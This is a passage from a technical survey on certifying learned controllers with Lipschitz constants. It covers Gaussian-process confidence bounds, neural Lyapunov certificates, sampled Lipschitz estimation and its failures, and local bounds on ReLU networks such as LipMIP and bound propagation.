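Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect on the intervals with SafeOpt, an algorithm meant to optimize an unknown function while trying only inputs whose value is above a safety threshold. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, so any failures came from the intervals. With δ = 0.01, at most about 100 of 10,000 runs should have tried an unsafe input.

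| Choice of β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Computed with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same fixed value of 2 in the pendulum experiment. The result doesn't apply directly to that experiment, because the test function was rougher and the task was different, but it shows that the shortcut can fail often even when the kernel is exactly right.

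Choosing a very large B is safe but may stop the learner from exploring at all. Increasing B loosens some bounds more than others. In one comparison in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), doubling the assumed norm widened the average interval by only 20 percent, from 20.3 to 24.4. But L_g doubles whenever B does. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data and lets it differ between regions, so a smooth region can have a smaller B than a rough one.

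Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, recommend assuming a Lipschitz constant L directly, because engineers can often get one from physics or a detailed simulation. If measurement noise never exceeds E, the function's value at z′ lies within E + L·‖z − z′‖ of a measurement y taken at z. Their algorithm relies only on this bound for safety and uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe input to try next. A poor kernel can therefore slow the learning but can't make it unsafe. However, repeated measurements don't average out the noise in the safety bound, and there is no proof that the algorithm explores as much as it could.

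For a Lyapunov certificate, I would also use an L_f from physics where possible, because it is easier to defend than a B that nobody can check.

### Removing L_f from the check

The grid theorem uses L_f to carry a result from a grid point to the states around it. If the confidence interval holds at all states and actions at once, as Berkenkamp and colleagues already assume, this step is unnecessary. At every state x, with z = (x, π(x)),

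v(f(z)) ≤ v(μ(z)) + L_v·β·σ(z).

The decrease condition therefore holds throughout a cell if the right-hand side stays below v(x) there. The true dynamics enter this comparison only through the confidence interval. Both sides have known formulas, so a program can bound them over the whole cell, for example with interval arithmetic.

In a one-dimensional example, the closed loop has v(x) = |x| and the cell runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The mean prediction at the centre is 0.3, its slope in the cell lies between 0 and 0.6, β is 3, and σ is at most 0.01. The next state is then at most 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.36, which is below 0.45, the lowest value of v in the cell, so the cell passes. With a kernel constant of 4 for the closed loop, the grid theorem requires a margin of (4 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.25. The guaranteed decrease at the centre is only 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, so the same cell fails.

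The gain comes from treating each cell separately, since replacing L_f by global constants for μ and σ would not shrink the margin. For the squared-exponential kernel, the learned part of the mean has Lipschitz constant ‖μ‖ₖ·a/ℓ, which is computable from the data, and σ has constant a/ℓ. Together they contribute (‖μ‖ₖ + β)·a/ℓ to the margin, which is at least the grid theorem's B·a/ℓ because β ≥ B.

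The shortcut also requires the interval to hold everywhere simultaneously. If it holds only at the grid points, the dynamics between them are unconstrained, and L_f is needed again.

### Lipschitz constants from the prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, obtain such an interval without B. They assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. At any single point, the error then follows a normal distribution, whose tails are easy to bound. They place a virtual grid with covering radius τ over the region, add up the failure probabilities at its M points, and use Lipschitz constants to reach the points in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is everywhere at most

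√(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(z) + (L_μ + L_f)·τ + a term for the change in σ between grid points.

The bound still depends on L_f, but using it requires no evaluations on the grid, so τ can be tiny. In a two-dimensional test, Lederer and colleagues set τ to 10⁻⁸. With δ = 0.01, M is about 10¹⁸ and the factor in front of σ is 9.6. If L_f were 100 times larger, a τ 100 times smaller would compensate, and the factor would rise only to 10.5. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) uses a later version of the bound and makes the same point about poor Lipschitz constants.

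This tolerance matters because the L_f that Lederer and colleagues derive from the prior is very loose. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so one can bound its largest value with high probability. In one dimension, with a squared-exponential kernel and a 1 percent chance of failure, their formula gives at least 32.6·a/ℓ, or 65 for a = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. In the two-dimensional test, they found their constant 10 to 100 times too large. An L_f this large would make the grid check impractical if it entered the combined constant, but it has little effect in the virtual grid.

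The formula of Lederer and colleagues requires a kernel with continuous derivatives up to the fourth order, which includes the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 but not the one with ν = 3/2. It also cannot be combined with the bound B that Berkenkamp and colleagues place on the RKHS norm. Lederer and colleagues assume that the function is drawn from a Gaussian process, and with the squared-exponential kernel such a function has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1.

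The guarantee also changes meaning, because its probability of 1 − δ now covers the choice of the function as well as the noise, while a real machine has one fixed set of dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues consider such a guarantee unsuitable for tasks that allow no failures. It also requires correct kernel settings, which Lederer and colleagues fitted to the data in the two-dimensional test.

### Neural models and the real system

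An engineer can also train a neural network φ to predict the dynamics. LipSDP then bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L_φ, but this is not a bound for the real dynamics, which can have a spike between two measurements where the network is nearly flat. Lederer and colleagues criticize earlier work on Gaussian processes for a similar mistake, using the constant of the mean prediction as the constant of the unknown function.

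Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, use both constants. Let every state-action pair z lie within a distance r of some sample y, and let e be the network's largest error on the samples. Then

‖f(z) − φ(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(z) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − φ(y)‖ + ‖φ(y) − φ(z)‖ ≤ e + (L_f + L_φ)·r.

They work in continuous time, where f gives the state's rate of change and v's rate of change must be negative. An error in f changes v's rate by at most L_v times the error. If v decreases faster than L_v·(e + (L_f + L_φ)·r) under the network model, it also decreases under the real dynamics. The solver dReal checks this stricter condition outside a small neighbourhood of the goal. Inside that neighbourhood, they rely on a linear model of the system, which they assume is known.

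| | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| System constant L_f | 45 | 33.2 |
| Network constant L_φ | 108 | 634 |
| Sample distance r | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Largest sample error e | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| L_v | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Margin from the formula | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| Margin used | 0.1 | 0.02 |

For the pendulum, the network's Lipschitz constant is 19 times the system's constant, L_f, and accounts for over 80 percent of the error bound. If the network's constant were no larger than L_f, the margin could be almost five times smaller. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the dynamics with a constant close to L_f, so the large constant here comes from training, not the task.

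The value of L_f comes from the pendulum's equation, even though the method is meant for unknown dynamics. An engineer with partial knowledge could get a similar number. For example, if the mass might be up to 10 percent lower than assumed, L_f rises from 33.2 to 35.7. For L_φ, the paper names LipSDP-Network, the variant whose bounds can be too small, so someone would have to recompute L_φ with LipSDP-Neuron.

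The listed sample distance is harder to repair. The pendulum's states fill a disc of radius 4, and its torque ranges from −20 to 20. Placing a sample within 0.00005 of every state-action pair would take at least 3.8 × 10¹⁵ samples, and covering only the pairs that the policy produces would still take more than 6 billion. The largest data set Zhou and colleagues describe has 9 million. The error argument is sound, but the sample distance is implausible, so the pendulum's margin is not proven. They tested the finished Lyapunov functions on the true equations, however, and report that the functions were valid there. They also note that their samples were free of noise, unlike real measurements.

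### Using an error bound that varies with the state

A single error bound for the whole region has to cover the places with the least data. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow a bound ε(x) that depends on the state. They write the real dynamics as ẋ = f(x, u) + G·d, where f is now the known model, the matrix G says which components the disturbance d can affect, and the length of d is at most ε(x). The Lyapunov function must then satisfy

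∇v(x)ᵀf(x, π(x)) + ‖Gᵀ∇v(x)‖·ε(x) < 0

outside a small ball around the goal. Compared with the margin of Zhou and colleagues, this replaces the global L_v by the gradient at each state, and counts only the directions in which the model can be wrong. If a pendulum's angle follows exactly from its velocity, for example, only the slope of v in the velocity matters.

Wei and colleagues take ε(x) as given. A Gaussian process could supply it as β·σ(x, π(x)), which is small near the data, and a neural model could supply it as e plus (L_f + L_φ) times the distance to the nearest sample. Either way, the certificate depends on a valid B, prior or L_f. If ε is positive at the goal, the disturbance can keep pushing the system away, so the system may settle only near the goal instead of converging to it.

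## Estimating constants from samples

Engineers often estimate a Lipschitz constant from samples when they have no formula, network weights or trusted kernel from which to derive one. The simplest method evaluates a function g at the sampled points and takes the largest slope between any two of them, |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖. Engineers who can compute gradients can instead take the largest gradient norm among the sampled points.

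Neither the largest sampled slope nor the largest sampled gradient length can exceed the smallest Lipschitz constant L*. By definition, |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L*‖x − y‖ for every pair of points, so no slope is larger than L*. A gradient's length is the limit of such slopes as the two points get closer, so it cannot be larger either. More samples can only raise the estimate towards L*. A certificate needs a number that is at least L*, so an underestimate can make it invalid.

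*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) also concludes that, unless every point has been sampled, the data can give a lower confidence bound on L* but no upper bound. It suggests raising α, the maximum allowed probability that the lower bound exceeds L*, so that the bound overestimates L* more often. But α only limits how often overestimates may occur and does not guarantee that any will.

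### A steep stretch that the samples miss

Suppose a function on the interval from −1 to 1 has slope 1 everywhere except on a stretch of width 0.01, where its slope is 50. A random point lands on the stretch with probability 0.005, so 100 random gradient samples all miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. If they all miss, the estimate is 1, but the smallest Lipschitz constant is 50. A 99 percent chance of hitting the stretch requires 919 samples, but calculating that number requires knowing the stretch's width.

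Slopes between pairs of samples give a better estimate here, because the steep stretch leaves the function 0.49 higher than it would otherwise be. The average slope between two samples 0.04 apart, one on either side of the stretch, is about 13. If the function rises and then falls back between the two samples, however, the slope between them is not unusual.

The spiked policy from the background section is such a case, and it receives a false certificate. Its spike, from 0.504 to 0.506, lies between two grid points, so the policy's slope is −1 both at every grid point and when computed from any pair of them. Both methods therefore estimate L_π as 1, although the true value is 253.5. This gives a margin of 0.04, the same as for the policy without the spike. At the grid points 0.50 and 0.51, v falls by about 0.19, so both pass and the check certifies that v falls everywhere between them, although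 the system gets stuck at 0.505.

The decrease test and the estimate both miss the spike because they use the same points. Fresh random points help little, since 100 of them miss the spike with probability 0.90. A neural network policy does not need a sampled estimate, because its weights give a guaranteed bound on its Lipschitz constant. For the dynamics of a real machine, samples may be the only information available.

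### Safety factors and limits on curvature

A common correction, which goes back to an estimator Strongin published in 1973, is to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor r. The result is a valid bound if r is at least the ratio of L* to the largest observed slope, which is 50 in the first example. The method gives no probability that the bound holds, and we can't tell from the samples whether r is large enough.

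A limit on curvature turns the sampled estimate into an upper bound. If the gradient itself has a known Lipschitz constant H, and every point lies within τ of a sampled one, then no gradient is longer than the longest sampled gradient plus H·τ. With H = 100 and τ = 0.01, adding 1 to the estimate is enough. A slope that climbs from 1 to 50 and returns to 1 within a width of 0.01 would require H to be at least 9,800, so H = 100 rules it out. The engineer still has to justify H, but can calculate it for a known formula or a network with smooth activations.

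### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

Instead of choosing a factor, one can try to infer the largest possible slope from the way the largest observed slopes are distributed. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, did this for functions of one variable. The procedure is to draw many batches of random pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Under this distribution, a batch maximum is at most w with probability

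exp(−((γ − w)/a)ᵇ) for w < γ,

and it never exceeds γ. The fitted γ is the estimate of L*.

The justification is a theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. If the maxima of batches of independent samples, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution as the batches grow, that distribution belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint. The theorem covers only the limit of infinitely large batches, so it doesn't give the batch size needed for a particular function.

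The function x|x|/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 has slope |x| at x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The maxima of batches of 100 gradient samples closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution with γ = 1, which matches this constant. If the function is changed to have a slope of 50 on a stretch of width 0.0001, its Lipschitz constant becomes 50, but the samples in fifty batches, 5,000 in total, all miss this stretch with probability 0.78. When they do, the fit is just as good and the estimate is still about 1. A batch would need about 92,000 samples to hit the stretch with probability 0.99.

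### CLEVER and its failures

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how much an image can change before the classifier's label may change. It takes the gap between the classifier's outputs for its chosen label and another label, and divides it by an estimate of the gap's local Lipschitz constant. Underestimating the constant therefore makes the score too large. For each estimate, they sampled gradients in 500 batches of 1,024 points near the image.

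Attacks can reveal some of these errors. If an attack changes the label with a perturbation smaller than the score, the estimated constant was too small. With one attack, this happened for 15 to 25 percent of the images on the classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target label, and for at most 4 percent on two other large classifiers. Weng and colleagues report that the score was only slightly larger than the perturbation in the Inception-v3 cases. They also tested how well the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima. The fit passed for nearly all images, even though some of the constants were too small, so passing the test does not show that the constant is large enough.

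The averages for some smaller classifiers have larger errors. The table gives scores in the 2-norm, and its last column is based on slopes between pairs of points, as Wood and Zhang proposed.

| Classifier and target label | Change that fooled it | CLEVER score | Score from pair slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer, least likely label | 2.58 | 1.41 | 8.03 |
| Digits, bounded ReLU, least likely label | 2.35 | 3.31 | 52.1 |
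| Small colour images, one hidden layer, second-choice label | 0.26 | 0.60 | 4.95 |

In the last two rows, CLEVER's estimate exceeds the size of the successful attack even on average. Pair slopes do much worse, probably because there are so many inputs. The slope between two random points measures the change in one random direction, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A digit image has 784 pixels, so for a linear function a typical pair slope is only about 1/28 of the gradient's length.

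Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER's estimate can be wrong by any factor. He puts a staircase function, with flat steps joined by steep ramps, in front of a classifier. The ramps can be so narrow that the sampled gradients are almost certainly all zero, and the classifier then appears perfectly robust. He concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He also points out that numerical rounding can flatten gradients in the same way without warning the user.

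Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for designers who know the network and can treat the staircase as the identity function when computing gradients. When this was done on a large classifier with coarsely rounded inputs, the scores stayed near or below those without rounding, instead of rising misleadingly. This answers the staircase example only for someone who knows that the staircase is there, because nobody can replace a hidden part of an unknown machine with a smoother one. The score also remains an estimate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly describes CLEVER as having a soundness problem, and Luo and colleagues say that such methods provide no formal certificates.

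### Planning with an estimated constant

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use extreme-value fitting to decide where a robot can trust a learned model. Let f be the true dynamics, g the model and e the model's largest error on its training points. If every state-action pair in a region lies within b of a training point, the error in that region is at most

ε = L·b + e,

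where L is a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. Zhou and colleagues' bound in the previous section has L_f + L_φ in this place. A constant for the error itself can be far smaller, because the model and the true dynamics largely change together. But since f is unknown, it has to be estimated.

The planner keeps the robot in the trusted region and requires that a correction in the next step can always bring the model back to the planned path. The true system then stays within ε of the plan. Such a correction needs at least as many controls as state variables, as in an arm whose joint velocities can all be set directly.

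To allow for error in the fitted γ, Knuth and colleagues add 1.96 times its standard error, for a confidence of ρ = 0.975. The method needs three constants, one for f − g and two for parts of the model, so they state that the guarantee holds for all time with probability at least ρ³, or about 0.93. They note that ρ is valid only as the number of pairs per batch goes to infinity. The method also assumes independent samples and deterministic dynamics.

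| System | Samples for the estimate | Fitted γ | Allowance added | Error bound ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.008 |
| Robot arm | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

All the reported tracking errors were within the bound, and the same planner without the trusted region often failed. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence for the 93 percent figure, because a run visits only a small part of the region where the constant has to hold.

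The arm's allowance is about 1 percent of the estimate with 275 samples, while the quadrotor's is about 5 percent with a million. The allowance measures how well the curve fits the observed maxima, and is a poor guide to how much of the region the samples cover. The arm has 14 inputs, seven joint angles and seven controls. In a 14-dimensional cube, a smaller cube half as wide fills only 1/16,384 of the volume, so 275 random points would all miss it with probability 0.98. The 275 points also yield at most 137 separate pairs across all batches, far from the limit the theorem describes. They seem to come from the same recordings as the training data, which are expert motions with random perturbations, and neighbouring points on a recorded motion are not independent.

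Two of the three estimates are avoidable because they concern the learned network. Knuth and colleagues say that LipSDP could not handle their networks, which had up to 4,000 hidden neurons. The faster semidefinite bounds, or even the layer product, would remove the sampling error from these two constants, but might make the plan more cautious.

### How many samples are enough

Without a limit on how quickly slopes can change, no finite number of samples is enough, since a steep stretch can always be narrower. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, studied what is possible with such a limit. The theorems also appear in Huang (2023), *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis. They concern functions on a d-dimensional cube with side M whose second partial derivatives are at most K in absolute value.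 Any method that estimates the smallest 2-norm constant to within ε for all such functions, from exact measurements, needs at least

n ≥ (MK/(20ε))ᵈ

samples. This is true even if the method chooses each point after seeing the earlier results. With M = 2, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 10ᵈ, which is 100 samples in two dimensions, a million in six and 10¹⁴ in fourteen.

Huang also gives an algorithm, LCLS, that achieves this growth rate up to a constant factor. It divides the cube into cells, fits a plane to the measurements in each cell by least squares, and returns the steepest gradient. Its computing time is proportional to the number of samples, whereas comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. In the thesis's experiments, methods based on pair slopes needed slightly fewer samples, but LCLS was faster.

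*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers estimating the Lipschitz constant as the largest slope between any two random samples. In its worst case, the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point, so two samples have to land near that point, on opposite sides along the steepest direction. With n samples in d dimensions, the probability that the estimate is off by more than δ is at most 3·exp(−nκδ²ᵈ⁻¹), where κ depends on d. In six dimensions, halving δ while keeping the same bound on this probability takes 2,048 times as many samples.

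### Measurement noise

Noise usually increases the slopes measured between pairs of samples. If each measurement can be off by up to E, the slope between two points at distance r can be off by up to 2E/r. With a true slope of 1, E = 0.01 and r = 0.001, the observed slope can be as high as 21. More data makes this worse because the closest pairs get closer together. Knuth and colleagues point out that two different measurements at the same input give an infinite slope.

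An estimate inflated by noise is not reliably safe, because the inflation is unrelated to the steep places that the samples missed. If E is known, subtracting 2E from each difference before dividing by the distance keeps every corrected slope at or below L*, so the estimate again errs only on the low side.

Averaging reduces noise but takes many more samples. For Gaussian noise with variance s² and uniformly random sample points, Huang proves that locating a point where the slope is within ε of the steepest requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

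s²·Mᵈ·Kᵈ⁺²·log(MK/ε) / εᵈ⁺⁴

when ε becomes small. In six dimensions, halving ε multiplies the required number by more than 1,000, compared with 64 without noise. LCLS matches this rate too.

### A 2026 case: railway power supply

Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, use estimated constants in what they call a deterministic verification. They study railway lines on which three to five substations feed the same overhead wire. After a short circuit, the phase angles of the substations' voltages have to return to their normal values. The state consists of the deviations of these angles, and v is φᵀφ, where φ is a tanh network. Time is continuous, so v's rate of change, ∇v·f, must be negative. Their check requires

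∇v(x)·f(x) < −L_v·(1 + L_f)·h

at every point of a mesh with covering radius h.

Liu and colleagues prove that v falls throughout the region if L_v·(1 + L_f) is a valid Lipschitz constant of ∇v·f and every mesh point passes. But their way of computing this constant does not ensure that it is valid. For L_f, they use the norm of the Jacobian at the equilibrium alone, although the power flows contain sines and cosines of the angles, whose slopes vary from state to state. For L_v, they use the largest gradient norm of v on the mesh. Each number is a lower bound on the corresponding smallest valid constant, so either can be too small.

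The formula would be unreliable even with exact values. The product ∇v·f changes both when f changes and when ∇v does, so a valid constant is

L_v·L_f + H·F,

where H is a Lipschitz constant of ∇v and F is the largest length of f in the region. The paper's formula has L_v in place of H·F. Take f(x) = −x and a function v with derivative x + 0.1·sin(100x) on the interval from −1 to 1. The formula gives at most 2.2, while ∇v·f reaches slopes above 11.

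With a valid constant, the mesh point nearest the equilibrium must also fail the check, just as grid points near the goal do in discrete time. So if every mesh point passes, as the paper's criterion requires, the constant must be too small. The paper describes no exemption for a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

The results do support the narrower claim that the trained functions decrease at the mesh points where the check succeeded. The system also recovered from all six short circuits, two for each network, in tests with real controllers connected to an emulated power network. The reported sizes of the regions of attraction, such as 62.6 percent for five substations, come from random sampling, which, like the mesh check and the recovery tests, does not certify the states between mesh points.

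Using estimated constants also affects the speed comparison. The method took 22 seconds for three substations and 2,361 seconds for five. A neural Lyapunov method whose solver searches the continuous region for counterexamples took 72 seconds for three and had not converged after 13 hours for five. However, that solver tries to produce a proof, which the mesh check with estimated constants does not provide.

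The paper's approach could be made rigorous. The dynamics have a known formula, so L_f and F can be bounded over the whole region, and the weights of the tanh network give bounds on L_v and H. But a larger constant would require a finer mesh. In five dimensions, doubling the constant multiplies the number of mesh points by 32, so the reported times do not show how long a valid check would take.

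## Local constants and direct bounds on the decrease

A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the state space, so one steep region widens the margin everywhere. The spike in the policy from the background section is only 0.002 wide, but it makes every grid point fail.

Suppose instead each grid point has its own constant, valid only in its cell, which here is the interval within 0.005 of the point. Only the cells around 0.50 and 0.51 touch the spike. In all the others, L_π is 1 and the margin is 0.04, so their points with |x| of 0.24 or more pass, as they do for the policy without a spike. The two cells that touch the spike correctly fail, because the system gets stuck at 0.505, where they meet.

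The proof of the grid theorem works with local constants because it compares each state only with the nearest grid point. The constants of the policy and the dynamics need to hold only in the cell around that point. The constant of v must also hold around the next states, as in the 2017 pendulum experiment.

### Finding the neurons that can switch

In a small cell, most ReLU neurons are either active everywhere or inactive everywhere. A program can find them by computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input over the cell. If both bounds are positive, the neuron's slope is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0. Otherwise the neuron may switch within the cell, and the program has to allow every slope from 0 to 1.

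The two-neuron network from the section on layer products, ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), has a global constant of 4 in the 1-norm. In the square cell that extends 0.1 in each direction from (1, 2), the first neuron's input lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second's between 0.8 and 1.2. Both neurons are therefore active, so the gradient is (2, 1) and the local constant is 2. In a cell of the same size around (0.2, 1), the first neuron's input ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, so the neuron can be active or inactive. The gradient is (−2, 2) + s·(4, −1), where s is the slope of the first neuron's ReLU and lies between 0 and 1. No entry exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the local constant is again 2.

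This calculation uses the offsets, which determine where each neuron switches. The layer product and LipSDP ignore them. It also leaves fewer activation patterns to check. The pendulum policy has up to 2⁶⁴ over the whole state space, but a cell in which three neurons can switch has at most eight, so a program can try them all.

### Exact local constants

For larger cells, Jordan and Dimakis compute the smallest local constant exactly with LipMIP, a mixed-integer program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each neuron has one such variable, and linear inequalities tie it to the sign of the neuron's input. Other variables represent the state and the entries of the gradient. The product of a gradient entry and a 0-or-1 variable is not linear, but linear inequalities can express it if the entry has known bounds. A solver then searches the cell for the state with the largest gradient norm.

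At a state where a neuron switches, the network may have no gradient, and software can return a wrong value. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but PyTorch takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be 0 and computes a derivative of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost all weights and offsets, allowing both slopes at the switching point gives the correct Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues see the exact treatment of switching points as the advantage of integer programming over estimates that assume smooth functions.

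LipMIP works in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a vector. It can take exponential time. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a common conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

They used LipMIP to measure the errors of faster methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and they measured the errors on boxes that extend 0.1 from an image. The second kind has ten inputs, and they measured the errors over the whole unit cube. LipLP is LipMIP with the 0-or-1 variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. FastLip bounds the gradient with intervals, much like the calculation above.

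| Method | Small boxes: error | Time | Whole cube: error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Layer product | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On small boxes, FastLip was tighter than LipSDP and about 10,000 times faster. On the whole cube, where many neurons can switch, LipSDP was far tighter. Part of LipSDP's error comes from converting its bound from the 2-norm. The local methods are better suited to a grid check because it consists of many small boxes. For the earlier grid of 270,000 cells, FastLip would take about nine minutes at 0.002 seconds per cell, while LipMIP would take about seven months at 69 seconds per cell.

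### Bound propagation

Between these extremes, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, bound the gradient with linear functions instead of intervals. Their program goes through the network from output to input, multiplying the gradient by each layer's slopes and weights.

Suppose a gradient entry J lies between −1.5 and 1.5 when the program reaches a neuron that can switch. Multiplying J by a slope between 0 and 1 gives a product in the same interval, and RecurJac, an improved version of FastLip, keeps only this interval. Shi and colleagues instead bound the product between (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2. This band is half as wide, and because it still depends on J, it can cancel against other terms in later steps. They prove that no other pair of straight lines gives a tighter band.

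If the bound is still too loose, the program picks a neuron that can switch and computes separate bounds for its active and inactive cases. The larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole cell, and the program can keep splitting cases this way for as long as time allows.

The table gives bounds in the ∞-norm for networks with 16 inputs. Converting LipSDP's results from the 2-norm multiplied them by 4.

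| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 24.3 | 33.0 | 49.4 |
| LipMIP | 12.1 (exact, 16 s) | 102.6 (stopped after 1,000 s) | 456.9 (stopped after 1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 21.5 (11 s) | 27.3 (103 s) | none after 1,000 s |
| RecurJac | 12.4 (17 s) | 20.3 (17 s) | 47.2 (17 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 12.3 (7 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 35.7 (7 s) |

A minute of splitting lowered the bound for the widest network from 35.7 to 28.7. LipMIP's bounds are valid even if it stops early, but at 64 neurons per layer its bound after 1,000 seconds was three times the layer product. For a six-layer convolutional network that classifies small colour images, the method of Shi and colleagues gave a bound of about 25,000 in 137 seconds, compared with a layer product of 87 million.

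The ∞-norm suits grid cells because a cube is the set of points within a fixed ∞-norm distance of its centre. For a function with one output, the Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the cell around (1, 2), the gradient (2, 1) gives a constant of 3. The cell's covering radius is 0.1, so the function changes by at most 0.3 from its value at the centre. The corresponding bound is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the 1-norm and about 0.32 in the 2-norm.

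Semidefinite programming can also bound local Lipschitz constants. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) supplement the slope restriction with the facts that a ReLU's output is never negative and never less than its input. Their method includes a test that can confirm the bound is exact. They say that the program is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first replace the network with a smaller one that computes the same function near the chosen input. This reduction is possible because neurons that can't switch on or off there act linearly.

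### Saturated actions

Motors have limits, so engineers usually clip the policy's output to an allowed range. If the network's output is above the upper limit throughout a cell, the clipped action is constant there and the policy's local Lipschitz constant is zero, even if the network's own constant is large. The bounds used to determine which neurons can switch are also enough to detect this case.

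In the earlier grid example, with L_v = 2 and L_f = 1.1, a policy constant of 10 gave a combined constant of 26.2. In a saturated cell the combined constant is 4.2, so the cell can be about six times as wide for the same decrease in v. The policy's constant then matters only where the action is within its limits, which may be a narrow band of the state space if the policy is steep.

### Splitting only the cells that fail

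With local constants, a program no longer needs to fix one grid spacing in advance. It can start with a few large cells and test each one. A cell that passes needs no further work. If v fails to fall at a state the program has evaluated, the certificate is wrong and the policy or v needs retraining. Otherwise, the bound is too loose to decide, so the program cuts the cell in two and tests both halves. Small cells appear only where v barely falls or the functions change quickly.

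*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) compares such a method with a uniform grid. A contraction metric is a matrix M(x) that measures distances between neighbouring trajectories, and the certificate shows that these distances shrink over time. It requires that the largest eigenvalue of another matrix, built from M and the dynamics, is never positive. On a grid, this eigenvalue must be at most −L·τ at every point, where L is the eigenvalue's Lipschitz constant.

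Preciado computes L from the coefficients of polynomial dynamics and metrics and rounds every result in the safe direction. The adaptive check bounds the matrix entries over each box directly, so it doesn't need L. On three finished metrics in two dimensions, the grid check took about 3 seconds each. The adaptive check used 121, 47 and 83 boxes and took between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds. The two checks prove slightly different margins, so their times are only roughly comparable.

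Higher dimensions remain difficult for both. Preciado estimates that a uniform grid would need 2.4 × 10¹¹ points in four dimensions if the ratio of slack to Lipschitz constant stayed the same as in two. In a three-dimensional test, the adaptive method certified 11 of 20 trained metrics, typically with about 10,000 boxes. It reached the limit of 12,000 boxes on the other nine without certifying them.

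The choice of grid also affected training. On a coarse grid, 19 of 20 runs stalled because their metrics met a training target weaker than the margin L·τ. When Preciado raised the target to match the margin, L grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million during training, the margin grew faster than the slack, and all 20 runs failed. On a grid of 2,001 by 2,001 points, the same training rule succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

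A metric from a network with only six hidden neurons had a median constant of 413, compared with 8.6 for the polynomial metrics on the same system. The network metric needed a grid of 64 million points, and even then only 13 of 20 runs succeeded. Its larger constant may come from the function itself or from looser bounds on it. The system did not need a network, since Preciado proves by hand that the constant matrix with 12 and 1 on its diagonal works.

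### Bounding the whole change in v

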